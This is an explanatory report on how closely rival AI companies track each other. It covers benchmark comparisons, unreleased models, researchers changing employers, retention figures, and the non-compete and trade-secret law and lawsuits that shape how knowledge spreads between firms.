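Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI led by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index. According to the breakdown in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Anthropic five points ahead, but Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) pointed out that this result came from an outdated version of the Intelligence Index, and that the two models tied at 53 on the current version.

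By mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI had both released successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering. These results alone don't show a meaningful lead for either company.

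Tests of longer, messier work separate the two companies more clearly. Epoch AI has been giving models tasks from its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

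Anthropic reported a similar difference in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it compared its new model with an OpenAI model from early September that OpenAI replaced about a week later. Anthropic's second-best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored about 21%.

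These results suggest that companies can tie on an index even when one has a real lead in useful work, but they don't show how long such a lead lasts. On Epoch AI's tasks, Anthropic went from level with OpenAI to 17 points ahead within weeks, and OpenAI's next model might close the gap as quickly. Measuring the lag would require knowing when OpenAI reaches 82%.

The most striking evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were level is that each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had long relied on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have up to three terms each. There are 2^n choices to check, and the hypothesis held that even the best algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with n. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by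 its AI, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

Two companies disproved the same famous hypothesis in the same month, which would be an odd coincidence if one were a year ahead. Both had probably built systems of similar strength that could solve the same problems, as would happen if the domestic lag in training methods were short. The double discovery doesn't show that ideas about 3-SAT passed between the companies. It is also only one case, which people noticed because of the coincidence, and problems that only one company solved would be evidence against a short lag.

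### What release dates leave out

All the lags in months above are counted from the day a company released a model, which can be long after the company had it. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, in April 2025. In between, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index and held it for 16 days. Counting from the announcement might erase Google's lead, although the released o3 may have been better than the announced version.

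Mythos Preview raises the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. OpenAI didn't release a model that strong until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. OpenAI led from December to June by release dates, but Anthropic may have had the stronger model internally for part of that time. This is uncertain because OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 Pro for a while before releasing it.

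Companies also consider their rivals' plans when choosing release dates. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026, and the September releases were two days apart. If a company holds back a finished model until a rival releases one, the two release dates will be close together however long the first company waited. This is a problem for the claim that company leads are short, because release dates would not reveal the lead of a company that hoards its best work, as in Kokotajlo's model.

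Hidden models also affect the national gap. RANE noted that the rankings in which Kimi K3 did well excluded Mythos. American companies may also spend longer on safety testing before release, which scaling01 guesses could add another month to the real gap. If so, the American lead is longer than it appears from released models, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

Training for the test can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Hong and colleagues compare some AI models to a high school student whose teachers prepare them for one particular exam. A follower can see from public benchmarks which skills to practise, and scaling01 finds that Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025. The same analyst lists other possible reasons, including that catching up is easier than leading and that Chinese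 companies may train on the outputs of American models. Kimi K3's weak FrontierMath results fit the suspicion that its strengths are concentrated in popular tests, but they would also fit a sensible decision by the company to work on programming before mathematics.

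## Researchers who move between AI companies

American AI companies constantly hire researchers from one another, and those researchers remember what they worked on. This helps explain why company leads are short, but hiring takes time to have an effect. Meta hired a group of leading researchers in the summer of 2025 and needed about nine months to produce a competitive model. Hiring therefore better explains how a struggling company recovers than how OpenAI overtook Google in 23 days.

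### What a researcher takes along

Often the most useful thing to know about a method is that it works. Suppose a team has 20 plausible training recipes, only one of them works, and each takes a week to test. Testing them in random order, the team needs ten and a half weeks on average to find the right one. A new colleague who has seen that recipe succeed elsewhere can cut this to a week. The knowledge can also be very short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that some of the secrets of training a model are "like a one line equation", though others are more complicated.

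It also helps to know what failed. If the new colleague doesn't know the right recipe but remembers which 12 of the 20 failed, the team has eight left to test and will find the right one in four and a half weeks on average. A researcher can pass this knowledge on without disclosing anything, by never proposing experiments they know will fail.

Engineering habits are harder to put into words. During a training run on thousands of chips, some chips fail, and the model's error sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Engineers have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy or change the settings, and a wrong decision can waste weeks of computing. Someone who has worked on several such runs will usually recognise trouble sooner. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists experience of running enormous experiments and judgement about which ideas to pursue among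 the things top researchers offer beyond papers and code.

Researchers also bring contacts. They know which former colleague solved which problem and can try to recruit that person. Sometimes a whole group moves together. In 2025 Meta hired all three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, according to Data Phoenix.

### What the new employer still has to do

A new hire can't lawfully bring the old employer's private code, data or model files, so the new employer has to build its own. Doing so has taken Meta a lot of work.

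By the spring of 2025 Meta had fallen behind. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed, and unlike its main rivals it had no reasoning model. On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced 11 new researchers in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. Seven came from OpenAI, where six had worked on reasoning models. Zuckerberg credited one of them, Trapit Bansal, with pioneering reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning. Another, Shengjia Zhao, was chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group within a month (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

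Meta released its first reasoning model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) describes the previous nine months of work. Meta's staff rebuilt the software for pretraining, the first stage of training. They changed the model's architecture, the selection of data, and the way training adjusts the model's parameters. They then trained a series of small models to measure how much computation the new recipe needed, because a mistake costs far more in a large model. They needed a new system for reinforcement learning, which Meta calls "notoriously prone to instability" at large scale. Alexandr Wang, who runs the group, also mentioned new infrastructure and data pipelines, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta still had to complete every step, though experienced hires may have made each one faster.

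Muse Spark was good but not the best. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It beat them on a difficult health benchmark, but Meta acknowledged that it was behind in programming and long agent tasks. These were Meta's own figures, and the company had earlier admitted to using special, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. Still, *Life After Llama* reported that Muse Spark came fourth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Meta released an updated version three months later, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the company's efforts to catch up appeared to be accelerating. But in mid-July, a year after the hires, Meta was still behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.

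Meta says that its new recipe can match Llama 4 Maverick, released a year before Muse Spark, with less than a tenth of the computation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei estimated that better algorithms make a given level of AI about four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about 20 months, so Meta made roughly 20 months of ordinary progress in 12. One would expect this of a company whose new hires were teaching it what its rivals already knew. The calculation is rough because it treats computation and cost as the same thing, and because Llama 4 was a weak starting point that made a large improvement easier.

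The timing is consistent with the hires having carried OpenAI's methods to Meta, but this evidence is circumstantial. Meta's account of Muse Spark doesn't trace any part of the model to a particular hire, and Meta could have learned from other sources, such as DeepSeek's paper on how it trained R1. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, point out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek don't compete with American ones for the same pool of researchers, so a company could evidently build a reasoning model without recruiting OpenAI's staff. Hiring probably saved Meta time, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

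### Where researchers went in 2026

Meta was the most aggressive recruiter in 2025, but most of the best-known moves of 2026 were to OpenAI and Anthropic. In January, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had started Thinking Machines. In July, The Information reported that another co-founder, Lilian Weng, was also returning to OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, she was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

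Google DeepMind lost two of its most famous researchers within days of each other in June. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Shazeer's move probably matters more for the race in general-purpose models, because he had been co-leading Google's Gemini, which competes directly with OpenAI's models, while Jumper's best-known work was on proteins.

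Researchers can also bring knowledge back to a company they left. Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI, and had moved to Meta by August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Each time, his new employer could benefit from what he had learned before. Several of Meta's expensive recruits also soon left, some for OpenAI, so Meta may have paid for people who then took knowledge of its plans to a rival.

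Nobody has a reliable count of these moves. The research service Keenable scanned press reports several times in August 2026 and got very different totals. *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14 moves since January 2025, while *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) lists 43 over almost the same period. Press reports also cover famous people more, and a little-known engineer who ran the training software might carry more useful knowledge than a Nobel laureate.

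### Companies founded by people who left

Researchers also spread knowledge by starting companies, and Anthropic is the most important example. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with five other former OpenAI colleagues, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this group was among the first to recognise, in 2019 and 2020, that fairly simple algorithms keep improving across many tasks with more computation and data. They had measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train and forecast that it would continue up to $10 billion.

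This is the closest thing to a documented case of people carrying a method from one frontier company to another, because one of the founders has described what they knew when they left. But the basic finding was already public, because OpenAI had published its measurements in January 2020. The founders' advantage was that they believed the finding and had practice acting on it. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed in it more strongly than most people at OpenAI.

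Even so, the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic needed a great deal of money and time. An early backer recalled in an a16z interview that Amodei told him the new company needed $500 million to get going. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in early 2024, about three years after its founding. If a frontier company needed only experienced people, this should have happened much sooner.

Thinking Machines struggled despite having people and money. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it had hired about 20 people from OpenAI before its public launch in February 2025. That July it raised about $2 billion, but by January 2026 it had released only one product, a tool for adapting existing open models. Kahn and Goldman suggest that such young companies lose staff because they can't match the cash that larger rivals pay, may not get enough chips,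 and often have no clear product plans. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, hadn't released a model by then either, and had lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta.

Such companies keep appearing. In 2024 two researchers left Google DeepMind to found Reflection AI. In 2026 David Silver, who had led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. In the model of leaks discussed earlier, each of these companies is a new holder of ideas. If one fails, its staff will probably take those ideas, and whatever they have learned since, to an established company.

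### How often people leave

The best-known retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which calculated the share of employees still at each company two years after they were hired. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Such an uneven flow would bring Anthropic far more knowledge from its rivals than they would get from Anthropic.

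These figures need some care because SignalFire took them from LinkedIn profiles that people write themselves, and because they include sales and office staff as well as researchers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the Anthropic group's hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023, and the company had only about 150 employees in 2023. With so few people, the two-point difference between Anthropic and DeepMind means very little, though the thirteen-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss.

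*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a newer analysis by the British data company Zeki Data, which used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 technical staff for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

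Ratios like these measure a company's growth better than the spread of its ideas to rivals. Zeki found that 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialised in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of its joiners. DeepMind probably still gained such specialists overall, though Nolan describes this as a net loss. At two joiners for each leaver, 100 leavers would include 19 specialists and 200 joiners would include 31. But DeepMind's rivals can still learn what the 19 leavers know, however many people replaced them.

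Together, the two sets of figures give a rough idea of how soon a secret leaves with someone. A two-year retention rate of 78% means that about 1% of staff leave each month. If 60% of them join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, as in Zeki's data, each person has about a 0.6% chance per month of taking an idea to one of those rivals. The average wait then depends on how many people at DeepMind know the idea:

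| People who know the idea | Average wait until one joins Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 months |
| 50 | 3.2 months |
| 200 | 0.8 months |

The calculation combines figures from different years and assumes that people leave independently. It may also overstate how often engineers leave. SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year, a lower rate than for any other type of staff. DeepMind's overall retention implies that about 12% of its staff leave each year. A rival also needs time to put a new researcher's ideas to use, as Meta's nine months of rebuilding showed.

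### What slows the spread

Limiting who knows a secret should help a lot. In the table, cutting the number of people from 200 to 10 lengthens the average wait from about three and a half weeks to 16 months. Amodei recommended this in 2023, warning that a company of 1,000 people who all know every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy. His reasoning also applies to people who change jobs. But researchers who don't know about an idea can't improve it or combine it with their own, so secrecy inside a company probably slows its research. It also makes the few who know the secret more attractive to rivals.

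Companies also pay people to stay. Nolan's 2025 article cites Reuters reports that some top OpenAI researchers earn more than $10 million a year, and that the company offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra equity, to staff whom Safe Superintelligence wanted to hire. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some researchers not to join rivals for six to twelve months after leaving. These payments haven't stopped researchers from moving, because rivals also have plenty of money. Meta's offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team from his startup, Character.ai, but he still left for OpenAI.

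Another obstacle is that much of the knowledge is spread across teams. A frontier model combines the work of many specialists, and someone who chose its data may know little about how its reinforcement learning works. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and long-lasting teams, so frequent departures disrupt them. This may be why companies like to hire colleagues together. But a hired group still has to fit in with its new employer's staff and software, and Fortune reported in 2026 that Meta's reorganisation left some employees disoriented.

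### Evidence from other industries

In the chip industry, researchers have traced knowledge more directly, because patents name their inventors and cite the earlier patents they build on. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut looked at where inventors worked when they cited important semiconductor patents, and used patent records to follow engineers from firm to firm. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, knowledge tended to stay local, and engineers' moves between firms helped explain how it spread within a region.

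One would expect this pattern if job moves shorten the domestic lag more than the foreign one. But job moves may not be the cause, since firms in Silicon Valley also share suppliers, investors and gossip. AI companies keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them, so the same test would miss much of the knowledge their researchers take to new jobs.

In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones, to find out when firms learn most from the people they hire. The new employer was more likely to gain knowledge when it was less tied to its own past methods, when the engineer's expertise differed from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core technology. If AI companies are similar, Meta was in some ways well placed to learn in 2025, since it had no reasoning model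 and was willing to replace its old software. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably learn less from hiring each other's staff, because they already know many of the same things.

That would also explain why leads at the top are short. To overtake Google so quickly, OpenAI must have had its model nearly finished when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Former Google researchers may well have contributed to OpenAI's model, but they would have had to bring their knowledge months before Google's release.

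## Non-compete and trade-secret law

When researchers left OpenAI's San Francisco offices for Meta in 2025, OpenAI could not lawfully make them wait before starting work. In much of the world, it could have used a non-compete agreement, which bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, where courts won't enforce such agreements against ordinary employees. Know-how can therefore reach a rival up to a year sooner, which matters a great deal to a company that has fallen behind. The rule explains much less about why OpenAI and Anthropic stay within weeks of each other.

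### California's rule

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it leaves someone "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The Supreme Court of California recounted in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008) that the state adopted this rule in 1872 in place of the common-law approach, under which courts uphold restraints they consider reasonable. Many other states still take that approach. California's exceptions mainly concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so the buyer of a startup can stop its founder from opening a competitor nearby.

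The accounting firm Arthur Andersen hired Raymond Edwards, the plaintiff in the 2008 case, as a tax manager in Los Angeles in 1997. His contract allowed him to join a competitor, but barred him for eighteen months from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, and for a year from soliciting his office's clients. Andersen argued that section 16600 voids only a total ban on practising a profession. The court held that even this narrow restraint was void.

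The same reasoning limits financial penalties. In 1965 the court ruled that a company could not cancel a retired employee's pension as a penalty for working for a competitor. An AI company would probably face the same obstacle if it tried to take back shares that a researcher had already earned. It can still promise shares that researchers receive only if they stay.

Two laws that took effect in 2024 strengthened the rule. Assembly Bill 1076 wrote the *Edwards* decision into the statute and required employers to tell affected staff that their non-competes were void. Senate Bill 699 makes a void non-compete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", according to the California Legislature's *CA SB699*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 699 (Caballero)* explains that employers may not even attempt to enforce one. Workers can sue employers who try, and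 can recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Littler. So a programmer who signed a non-compete in Boston can move to San Francisco and ask a California court to protect the new job.

A court in Boston may not apply California's ban on non-competes. In 2024 Michael Hermalyn left the Massachusetts betting company DraftKings to work for its rival Fanatics in Los Angeles. A federal appeals court applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. California can therefore protect a move between two companies in San Francisco much more reliably than a move into the state.

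### What employers can still enforce

Departing researchers still have to keep their old employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training code, unpublished model designs and private datasets can all qualify. So can the knowledge that an expensive method fails. A company would struggle to prove that a former employee had misused that knowledge, though, because a rival's decision not to run an experiment leaves nothing to observe. General skill and experience don't qualify. Employers can also enforce confidentiality agreements and claim inventions that staff made for them.

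Courts in some other states go further and accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. In a well-known 1995 case, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo executive out of a similar job at Quaker for several months, on the theory that he couldn't help relying on PepsiCo's plans. California rejects this doctrine. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, traces the rejection to a 2002 decision, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. The court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete after the fact. A later California case established that possessing a secret without using it isn't misappropriation.

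The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has a similar limit. It lets companies sue in federal court, but a judge may not use it to stop someone from taking a job. The judge may place conditions on the job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

These rules restrict the movement of tacit knowledge only when it leaves in a recognisable form. An OpenAI researcher who copies a training script breaks the law, but one who joins Meta with good instincts about which scripts to write does not, even if OpenAI paid for all the experiments that formed those instincts.

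### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The best-known argument that this legal difference matters comes from comparing two older technology clusters, Silicon Valley and Route 128, the ring road around Boston. The two had about the same number of technology jobs in 1975, but over the next fifteen years Silicon Valley added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian attributed this to culture, arguing that Californian engineers changed jobs and exchanged ideas freely, while Boston's large, self-contained companies expected loyalty.

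Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that the law came before the culture. Massachusetts enforced reasonable non-competes and California didn't. An engineer in Boston who wanted to join or start a competitor risked a lawsuit, so engineers there usually stayed at one company for a long time. Californian engineers changed companies and took their knowledge with them. Gilson thought this mattered most when an industry's original product grew old. Boston's companies specialised in minicomputers and declined when customers switched to personal computers. In Silicon Valley, people could quickly combine knowledge from several companies into something new.

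Gilson also explained why companies wouldn't choose this arrangement on their own. Each company would like to hire freely from its rivals while binding its own staff, but if they all bind their staff, none can hire from the others. California's rule prevents companies from doing this, so each one loses some secrets and gains access to everyone else's. Gilson called the rule a historical accident of how the young state wrote its legal code, and he was cautious about telling other states to copy it.

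Silicon Valley and Boston differ in many ways besides their contract law, which weakens Gilson's comparison. California had its rule for about a century before Silicon Valley pulled ahead, and Boston's bet on minicomputers might have failed under any law. *The Case for Noncompetes* (Barnett and Sichelman, 2020) adds that the laws differed less in practice than on paper. Massachusetts courts sometimes refused to enforce non-competes, while Californian employers could discourage departures with deferred pay and trade-secret suits. Gilson's mechanism is plausible, but the history of two regions can't establish how strong it is.

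### What later studies measured

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested the first step of the argument, that Californians change jobs more often. They used a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, about 2.4% changed employer in an average month. Living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by about 0.8 percentage points. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed jobs often, which points to state law more than to anything special about Silicon Valley.

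But Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than people in other states, even though section 16600 applies to them too, so the law alone evidently doesn't make people move. Fallick and his colleagues suggest that moving pays especially well in computing, where companies can improve one component without redesigning the whole machine, and the company with the best component needs more engineers quickly. AI companies also want proven people, but a frontier model is less modular than a 1990s personal computer, so the comparison is imperfect.

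Michigan's 1985 repeal of its ban on non-competes was closer to an experiment, because it was apparently an accident. The state had banned them since 1905, and its legislature repealed the ban along with many other old statutes when it reformed antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors between employers, and compared Michigan with states that still didn't enforce non-competes. It found that the change reduced inventors' mobility by about 8% relative to the other states, and by roughly twice as much for inventors who specialised in a narrow field.

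An accidental repeal is useful evidence because employers hadn't lobbied for it in response to some other trend. But a move shows up in patent data only when someone patents at both the old company and the new one, so this approach, like the chip-industry studies, would miss many AI researchers. The larger effect is probably the better guide to frontier researchers, because they are narrow specialists.

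More movement of employees between companies doesn't necessarily mean more innovation. Suppose a company spends $100 million to find a training method that earns it $20 million for each month its rivals lack it. It breaks even after five months. If a rival learns the method in three months by hiring someone, the company loses $40 million and would have done better not to look for it. The main economic argument for non-competes is that they encourage investment by preventing such losses. Jessica Jeffers found some support for this in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024). After states made non-competes easier to enforce, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, but fewer new companies entered those industries.

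Enforcing non-competes seems to reduce innovation overall. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, 2023) examines every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014 and finds that a typical tightening of the law reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. It concludes that the loss was not limited to worthless patents. Most of these legal changes were modest, so the result may not scale up to a complete ban on non-competes.

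The investment argument is probably weaker for frontier AI than for most research. Much of what these companies spend goes to chips and data centres, which a departing researcher can't take with them. A company that expects to lose its ideas in three months may still build a data centre, since it will need one to use other companies' ideas. It has less reason to spend a year developing a difficult method that one researcher could take to a competitor.

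### xAI v. OpenAI

The most relevant trade-secret case between frontier AI companies ended in June 2026 with a clear victory for OpenAI over Elon Musk's xAI. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all for OpenAI. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another had copied files to a personal device. It sued Li in August and OpenAI in September, accusing OpenAI of trying to obtain its secrets through these hires.

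According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI's case against Li led to a temporary order that barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. This protected xAI's code but damaged its other case, because OpenAI was unlikely to have used Li's files if he never worked there.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote in the order, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Two of the employees had messaged the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted app at about the time they took files, but Lin did not think this showed that OpenAI had encouraged them. Another tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting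 at OpenAI. Lin accepted that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the employees.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused because it should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The revised complaint relied partly on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, this time for good. xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In the passage that matters most for other companies, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes, she warned that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past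 work".

A company can lawfully use job interviews to learn what a candidate is good at, and it can learn quite a lot from that. To stay within the law, it only has to avoid asking for secrets, accepting files, or using either.

Even a stronger complaint would have had difficulty proving use. An employer whose salesman takes a customer list can see the new employer calling its customers, but nobody can tell from a finished AI model which code or advice shaped it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden suggests using the speed of a rival's progress as evidence, as the self-driving company WeRide did in 2019. A rival founded by WeRide's former chief executive had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the judge granted an injunction.

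That argument is harder to make about frontier AI, where companies constantly release better models and several may find the same method at once. Meta's nine months from hiring to Muse Spark were quick, but not impossibly so. Plaintiffs also can't count on the defendant having to prove its innocence. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a $40 million trade-secret verdict and ordered a new trial because the jury had wrongly put part of the burden on the defendant. The plaintiff should have had to address whether others could lawfully discover the secrets.

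### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple has got further against OpenAI than xAI did, in a case about devices rather than AI models. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan and the engineer Chang Liu. Both men had worked at Apple, as had more than 400 other OpenAI employees. Apple alleges that Tan and Liu directed Apple employees interviewing at OpenAI to describe unreleased products, components and suppliers. Axios reports that Apple also accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to extract information from candidates. If Apple can prove this, it will have evidence about the hiring company's conduct, which xAI lacked.

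OpenAI denies the claims and argues that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft to discourage its staff from leaving. It has also accused Apple of benefiting from confidential information taken from OpenAI. Hours before a hearing on 14 October, OpenAI told the court that someone who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for this.

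At the hearing, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Two days later, he instead approved an agreement in which OpenAI and the other defendants promised not to use Apple's secrets and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held Apple's information. The agreement settled Apple's request for an injunction without deciding whether anyone had taken a secret, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). Davila later ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its employees' devices and its recruitment (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

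The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, 374 days after Apple sued (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*). That wait is more than four times the 85 days that a company has typically spent in first place on Epoch AI's index. A verdict about a training method would usually come after several rivals had overtaken it. Early orders are more useful. They can require a rival to quarantine files, search laptops or drop a particular recruit, and the cost of a suit may discourage careless hiring. None of the orders in these two cases stops people from using remembered knowledge that counts as general skill.

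Lawsuits over copied files can still be expensive. In 2018 Uber settled a case over self-driving technology by giving Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million. Waymo had accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left. A company that hires the same engineer without the files faces much less legal risk.

### Washington, Britain and China

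Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington State, where employers can still enforce non-competes against well-paid staff. In 2005 Microsoft sued when Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition expert, left to run Google's new operation in China. A Washington judge let him recruit staff but barred him from technical work on search and speech until trial, and the companies settled that December. Microsoft has since dropped non-competes for most of its American employees, but not for its senior leaders. A 2026 state law will void nearly all non-competes from 30 June 2027.

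The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a nationwide ban on non-compete agreements in April 2024, but a judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and turned to challenging individual employers, which left the states to decide whether to ban the agreements.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than necessary. Google DeepMind reportedly keeps some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, and Nolan notes that they receive their normal salaries during that time. Continued pay probably makes the terms easier to defend, and it makes the wait more comfortable. But someone who spends a year away from frontier research misses several generations of models, and what they know about DeepMind's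 methods loses most of its value to a rival.

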